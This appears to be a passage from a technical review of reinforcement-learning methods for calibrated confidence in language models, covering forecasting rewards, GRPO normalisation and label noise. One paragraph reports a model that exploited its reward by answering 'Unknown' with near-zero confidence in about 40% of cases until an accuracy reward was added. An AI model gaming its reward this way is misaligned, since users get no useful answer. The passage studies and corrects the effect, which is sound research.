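*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses the same reward as RLCR and reports that the model, which had been confident in its wrong answers, became uncertain when it was wrong. Measurements inside the model suggest that it already had information about its chance of being right, and that training changed how it converted this information into a stated confidence. If so, a faulty verifier might distort only that conversion, and a small set of correct labels might be enough to repair it.

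### Training forecasters on resolved questions

A model that forecasts yes-or-no events states only a probability, so the negative Brier loss can serve as the whole reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts had a Brier loss of 0.190 and a calibration error of 6.2 points, compared with 0.215 and 8.9 points for the untrained model. Polymarket's prices did better than both, at 0.151 and 4.3 points.

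Standard GRPO produced many extreme forecasts even though the reward was strictly proper. It put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when Turtel and colleagues stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to r. Under the Brier loss, a yes pushes the forecasts up in proportion to 1 − r, and a no pushes them down in proportion to r. On average, these pushes balance when r is 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pushes equally strong, so the forecasts drift towards 100% because yes is the more common outcome. Using absolute error as the loss has the same effect.

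Two later projects also trained forecasters with a Brier reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained on new events for eight consecutive days, and accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to search the web before forecasting. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%. The model's Brier loss on 265 questions was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference too small to show which is better. Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.250.

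Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gave both an answer and a probability. With the RLCR reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. This happened because the expected reward is s², where s is the chance of being right, so finding an answer with a 10% chance of being right adds only 0.01. They then added a second reward for being right, which raises that gain to 0.11 without changing the confidence that maximizes expected reward. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

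Their experiment comes closest to an independent check, because one language model graded the answers in training and another graded them in the final tests. The two graders agreed about 97% of the time, and a manual check found both at least 95% accurate. But both compared answers with an answer key taken from a news article, so neither could detect an error in the key. With 302 test questions, a shift of a few points in confidence would be hard to see.

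### Has anyone tested the predicted shifts?

None of these reinforcement-learning experiments varied the verifier's error rates, so they did not test the predicted shifts in confidence. The closest evidence comes from ordinary supervised training. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to choose among listed options, such as which department should handle a message. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones, then tested the model on 1,065 examples with unaltered labels. The rough prediction in the table multiplies the model's average confidence when trained without added errors by the share of training labels left unchanged.

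| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence | Rough prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | – |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% | 84% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% | 75% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% | 56% |
| 20%, with an easily confused option | 79.4% | 72.2% | 75% |

Confidence fell much faster than accuracy and ended up close to the prediction. Khan and Misri ran each noisy version only once. They also used corrupted labels to adjust the model's probabilities after training, so the training, the adjustment or both could have caused the fall. The calibration error changed little at first, from 7.0 points without added errors to 6.4 points with 10% of labels replaced, because the model had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

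Errors can also distort a threshold chosen after training. *IntroConformal* (2026) flipped some of the labels used to decide when a vision-language model's claims were reliable enough to keep. With 15% flipped, the abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%.

Researchers could test RLCR directly on Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic problems by flipping the verifier's decisions at known rates during training, then comparing the model's stated confidence with the exact results. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), a fully trained model should state about 80% confidence when it is certain to be right and 10% when it is certain to be wrong.
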